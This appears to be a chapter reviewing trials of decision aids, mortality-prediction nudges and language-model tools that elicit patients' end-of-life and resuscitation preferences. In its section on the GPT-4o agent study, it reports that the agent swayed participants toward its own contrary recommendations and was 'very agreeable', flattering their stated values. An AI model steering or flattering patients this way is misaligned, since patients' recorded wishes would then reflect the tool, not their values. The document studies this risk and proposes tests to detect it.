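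Some mistakes in interpreting a patient's words also do more harm than others. If a model sets Ruth's weight for a day in hospital at −0.04 instead of −0.05, she still gets treatment B, but if it treats Grace's refusal of blood as a strong dislike, she could be given a transfusion she refused. A clinician should therefore confirm every refusal with the patient, even when there is no time to check the weights.

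## Trials of tools that ask patients what they want

Long before language models, doctors could give patients decision aids that explained their options and helped them work out how much an extra month of life was worth to them. An AI tool that asks patients about their values should do at least as well as these aids.

### What decision aids achieve without AI

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, covers 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. Each trial compared a decision aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

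In 21 of the trials, researchers measured whether people made an informed choice that matched their values, which is close to the measure Debrabander and Mertes suggested for Watson. People with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make such a choice. If 40 in 100 patients did so under usual care, for example, about 70 would do so with an aid. The reviewers have moderate confidence in this result and high confidence in these:

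| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about one's own values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No significant difference | 22 |

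The aids took little of the doctors' time. Using one during a consultation made it 1.5 minutes longer, and using one beforehand made no significant difference to its length.

The review counts it as a benefit that fewer patients left the decision to the clinician. This is probably a benefit for most people, but some patients want a doctor or relative to decide for them, and a tool that talked them out of this would go against their wishes.

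Developers added machine learning to decision aids before ChatGPT existed. In 2021, Jayakumar and colleagues published a trial with 129 people who had knee osteoarthritis and might need a knee replacement. One group used a program that explained the options, asked about preferences and predicted each person's results from surgery, while the other group received only educational material. The program's users scored about 20 percentage points higher on a measure of decision quality. But ordinary decision aids also ask about preferences, so this comparison can't show how much the predictions added.

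### A Swiss trial of conversations about resuscitation

In *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions*, Becker, Gross and colleagues tested a decision aid on a question much closer to Ruth's. They randomly assigned 206 junior doctors at six Swiss teaching hospitals to discuss code status either in their usual way or with a new method. The new method combined training, feedback, a checklist and a decision aid, and had doctors tell patients what outcomes to expect.

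Half of the 1,370 patients in the new-method group chose a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with 37.2% of the 1,293 patients in the other group. The new-method group was also less uncertain about the decision, with an average score of 14.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 21.8 in the other group.

The most likely explanation is that patients learned how seldom resuscitation works, since the Swiss survey by Meier and colleagues linked that knowledge to refusal. If so, the new method brought patients' orders closer to their values. But the main outcome was the share of patients who chose a do-not-resuscitate order, which would also rise if doctors had talked some patients into refusing. The fall in uncertainty doesn't rule this out, because people often feel sure after hearing a persuasive argument.

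The total number of do-not-resuscitate orders can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 patients would refuse resuscitation if they understood it. Under usual care, 37 patients have an order, but two of them don't want it. Another 15 patients lack an order they would want, so 17 patients have the wrong code status. A one-sided conversation then raises the number of orders to 50, which matches the number of patients who would want one. But if ten of those orders are unwanted, ten other patients lack an order they would want, and 20 patients now have the wrong code status.

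### Predicting death to prompt a conversation

A decision aid won't help Ruth if her oncologist never raises the subject. Oncologists fail to recognise more than half of the patients who have no more than 6 to 12 months to live, according to Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. Their trial at the University of Pennsylvania used an algorithm to tell clinicians which patients to talk to:

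1. Every Thursday, the algorithm used data from medical records to estimate the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week.
2. Each clinician received an email with the number of serious-illness conversations they had held in the past four weeks and a comparison with their colleagues.
3. The email linked to a list of up to six of the clinician's patients with the highest risk, leaving out anyone below 10%.
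4. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician received a reminder by text message, unless they had opted out or the patient had had such a conversation in the past two months.

The system estimates only how likely Ruth is to die soon, and she says what she wants. Even so, the 10% cut-off contains a value judgement. By the threshold formula, it suits someone who thinks missing a conversation with a dying patient is nine times as bad as holding one too early.

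Nine cancer clinics started using the system in stages during 2019, and the clinics still waiting served as the comparison. The trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients before the prompts and at 15.2% afterwards. Clinicians at the waiting clinics were already getting weekly emails that compared them with their peers, so the increase probably came mostly from the lists and text messages.

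The effect lasted. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks and found an increase from 3.4% to 13.5% of high-risk visits. Even with the prompts, however, only 31.4% of the patients who died had a recorded conversation. The team also looked at the care these patients received near the end of life:

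| Outcome among patients who died | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolment in a hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Only the fall in cancer drug use was statistically significant, and its size is uncertain. The odds of late treatment fell by about 30% in the raw figures, but by an estimated 75% after adjustment for the clinic and the stage of the trial. Only 24 patients in the group without prompts received such treatment, so a few cases could change the estimate considerably.

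Manz and colleagues describe late drug treatment as low-value care. They are probably right for most patients, because drugs given two weeks before death have little time to help. But the trial did not compare the treatment patients received with what they had asked for. The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care* quotes Manz saying past research has shown that these conversations help patients get care that matches their goals. Yet in 2020 Manz and colleagues noted that an earlier randomised trial, which mainly trained clinicians to use a conversation guide, had not shown this. The earlier trial did reduce patients' anxiety and depression, which is a good reason to hold the conversations.

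### Who should get the reminder

Manz's group later tested whether patients could start end-of-life conversations themselves. According to EMJ's *Clinician ‘Nudges’ Foster End-of-Life Conversations in Cancer Care* (2026), the trial enrolled more than 1,000 people starting a treatment associated with a poor prognosis. One group received a letter and questionnaire encouraging them to discuss their wishes. In a second group, the patient's clinician received an email the day before the visit. A third group had both and a fourth had neither. HealthDay (2026) also reports results from language-processing software that searched the free text of doctors' notes for these conversations.

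| Reminder | Conversations in the standard field | Free-text notes included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 22.6% |
| Letter to the patient | 10.6% | 22.3% |
| Email to the clinician | 16.7% | 28.8% |
| Both | 17.3% | 32.5% |

The letter alone made no difference, perhaps because patients were waiting for the doctor to raise the subject. The second column also shows that a hospital counting only the standard field would miss roughly half the conversations.

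Reminders have worked less well in hospital wards. In *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention*, Lee, Kross and colleagues (2022) ran a trial of 150 patients to test a guide tailored to the individual patient and given to both patients and clinicians. The guide significantly increased the number of documented discussions. A later trial at three American hospitals tested a one-page version given only to clinicians. Clinicians documented a discussion within 30 days for 34.5% of the 1,255 patients in the guide group and 30.4% of the 1,257 others, or about one extra discussion for every 24 guides. The gain was 10.2 percentage points among patients from racial and ethnic minorities and a non-significant 1.6 points among white patients.

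Newer prompts to clinicians could include what the patient has already said. In a 60-participant pilot listed on Veeva, a clinical trials directory, a language model summarises a patient's earlier conversations and emails the summary to the clinician. This could save patients from explaining themselves to every new doctor, but a mistake in the summary would also reach all of them. Trials should therefore ask patients whether the summaries are accurate, as well as asking clinicians whether they are useful.

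Other hospitals have used predictions of death to trigger palliative care consultations. *Recognising dying* (Lester, Tavabie and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Palliative Connect. Consultations rose by 74% and documentation of advance care planning by 38%, though the patients' own doctors accepted only 57% of the consultations it triggered. The doctors who declined may have been ignoring good advice, or they may have had information about these patients that the model lacked.

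A conversation with a trained person is a useful comparison for any of these systems. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, describes a trial of nearly 600 older or seriously ill people at three emergency departments. Those in the intervention group watched a five-minute video and had a structured conversation with a trained clinician, who passed a summary to the people treating them. The hospital group reports that this increased advance care planning. A chatbot that asked the same questions would cost less, but it might not work as well.

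The National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026) announced two webinars on this kind of system, for 5 and 8 October. The topics included what a hospital should do once an algorithm has identified a patient, and what AI may miss or distort when it interprets a conversation. The organisers wanted to highlight existing evidence and did not plan to issue formal recommendations.

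### Advice written by a language model

In these programmes, software chose which patients to approach or when, and a clinician held the conversation. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) tested model-written advice. They randomly assigned 189 Chinese emergency patients with advanced cancer to read structured advice about life-sustaining treatment from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek. The main outcome was the change in each patient's score on a scale of care preferences.

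The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new option is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin, here 1.7 points. DeepSeek's advice changed scores by 0.10 points less than the clinician's, and ChatGPT's changed them by 0.35 points more. Across both confidence intervals, the true differences were probably between −0.75 and 0.94 points, so on average the models influenced patients about as much as the clinician did.

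That would be good news for a blood pressure drug, because lowering blood pressure is the point of taking it, but changing a patient's preference is not a benefit in itself. If the clinician's advice had led patients to the wrong choice, a model whose advice had an equally strong effect would also have passed the test. No group went without advice, so the trial can't show what patients would have preferred without it. Similar averages could also hide differences between individuals, for instance if the clinician's advice changed the minds of patients who had misunderstood their prognosis and the model's changed the minds of those who were easily persuaded.

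The models' advice scored higher for readability, especially DeepSeek's. The paper also concludes that patient satisfaction was higher with the models, but its results show no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.578).

### An agent that changes its user's mind

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* looks more closely at how a tool can influence its user. The 15 participants, all aged 40 or over, trained its GPT-4o agent by deciding in five medical scenarios whether they would want resuscitation. They chose first, then read the agent's recommendation and reasoning, and reported whether it matched what they would want.

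The prototype's 86.7% agreement comes from that last step. Participants accepted the agent's recommendation in 65 of the 75 decisions, but in nine of those it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen. The recommendation matched their original choice in 56 decisions, or 75%. Always giving the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the original choices.

The agent was only slightly better than a majority guess at predicting what people would choose, but when it contradicted them, they adopted its view in nine of 19 cases. The study does not show whether these changes were improvements. The agent may have reminded people of something they cared about and had overlooked, or it may simply have sounded sensible. Researchers could test this by having the agent argue for a randomly chosen answer in some scenarios. If people accepted the random advice about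 as often, the agent's reasoning was persuading them whether or not it fitted their values.

One participant said she did not know how to speak for herself, but "the bot give me words that describe what I'm feeling". People like her may have the most to gain from such a tool, but they are probably also the easiest to steer, because they have no clear wording of their own to compare with the agent's. Another participant complained that the agent was "very agreeable" and wanted it to be more critical. An agent can flatter people about their stated values and also steer them by telling them which choice those values imply.

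Participants also asked for facts the agent had not given them. One wanted it to describe how much she would suffer after resuscitation and what her chances were. Without that information, she said, she would assume that she would return to normal, and she would say yes. A tool that only asks for preferences would record her "yes" without correcting the mistaken assumption behind it.

Trials of conversational tools with real families are only beginning. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members*, plan a pilot in Hong Kong in which a chatbot supports a nurse who discusses care planning with the families of nursing home residents. They say a major barrier to planning is families' reluctance, which comes from believing that aggressive treatment helps. Part of the nurse's job is to correct a family that thinks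 a feeding tube will cure dementia. But if the family knows what the tube can do and still thinks their mother would want every possible treatment, the plan should include their view of her wishes.

### How a trial could detect steering

Because many people form their preferences while answering, even a good tool will influence those preferences. This influence is welcome if it comes from accurate facts and the patient's own reasons, but it becomes steering if the result depends on the wording, the order of the options or the hospital's preferences.

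Penn DBEI, the biostatistics department at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an intensive care trial of two prompts for clinicians treating seriously ill patients on ventilators. One encouraged them to discuss the prognosis and the other to offer care focused on comfort. Neither shortened hospital stays, which was the main aim, but the comfort-care prompt led to more discharges to hospice and earlier orders for comfort care, so a prompt's content may matter. Many patients and families may have wanted comfort care that nobody had offered, or some may have heard the offer as a recommendation, and counting the orders can't distinguish between these explanations.

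Most of the trials could detect only part of the problem. Becker's team compared randomly assigned groups, so they can show that their method changed patients' choices on average, but not that the new choices were better. Yu's team measured preferences before and after the advice, but had no group without advice. In the Penn trials with oncologists, researchers counted conversations and treatments but did not record what patients preferred. The best evidence comes from the 21 decision-aid trials that measured whether informed choices matched people's values, because a tool that pushed everyone towards the same treatment should do badly on that measure. Researchers still have to ask about values separately from the tool, because if the tool has persuaded Ruth that comfort matters most to her, her refusal of chemotherapy will match her stated values.

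A direct test would use two versions of the same tool, with the same facts but a different order of options or a different default. If 60% of patients refused a ventilator after using one version and 50% after using the other, then for at least 10 in every 100 patients, the recorded wish would depend on which version they got. The researchers could ask again a week later in neutral words and see who had changed their mind. They should also check whether patients remembered the facts, since a patient who has forgotten the odds may be repeating the tool's conclusion.

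### Why less treatment is not the goal

Researchers in this field often count a fall in treatment as a success. *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* describes an Australian trial that alerted hospital doctors to 4,268 older patients who might be near the end of life. The alerts were meant to reduce admissions to intensive care, but they made no difference. If admissions had fallen, the researchers would have counted that as an improvement, even if some patients had wanted intensive care.

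One reason to expect good tools to reduce treatment on average is that full treatment is usually the default, and many people overestimate what it can do. Asking patients what they want and giving them the facts should therefore lead more of them to refuse it. But mistakes can also lead to too little treatment, as with the patients in the AHRQ PSNet summary who had do-not-resuscitate orders they did not want.

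A patient can also understand the odds and still want treatment. One participant in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* had lost her husband and knew that resuscitation rarely works. She chose it in most scenarios anyway, because she wanted her children to know that everyone had tried. A tool that kept explaining the survival figures would not have addressed her reason, and her choice would have counted as a failure in a trial that measured success by how many patients refused resuscitation.

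People may also refuse treatment because they can't imagine adapting to an illness or injury. In Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, the bioethicist Rebecca Weintraub Brendel says that some people with devastating injuries, even severe spinal cord injuries, report after a year that their quality of life is better than before. A tool that asked a newly injured patient about ventilators and recorded a firm refusal might have asked too soon. Telling her how others in her position felt after a year could lead her to choose more treatment, and that could be as good a result as Ruth's decision to go home.

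Hospitals and insurers also have a financial interest in the answer, because intensive care is expensive. One participant in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* said that his trust in the agent would depend on who owned and ran it. That is a good reason for someone other than the owner to run the two-version test, and to repeat it whenever the owner changes the model or the wording.
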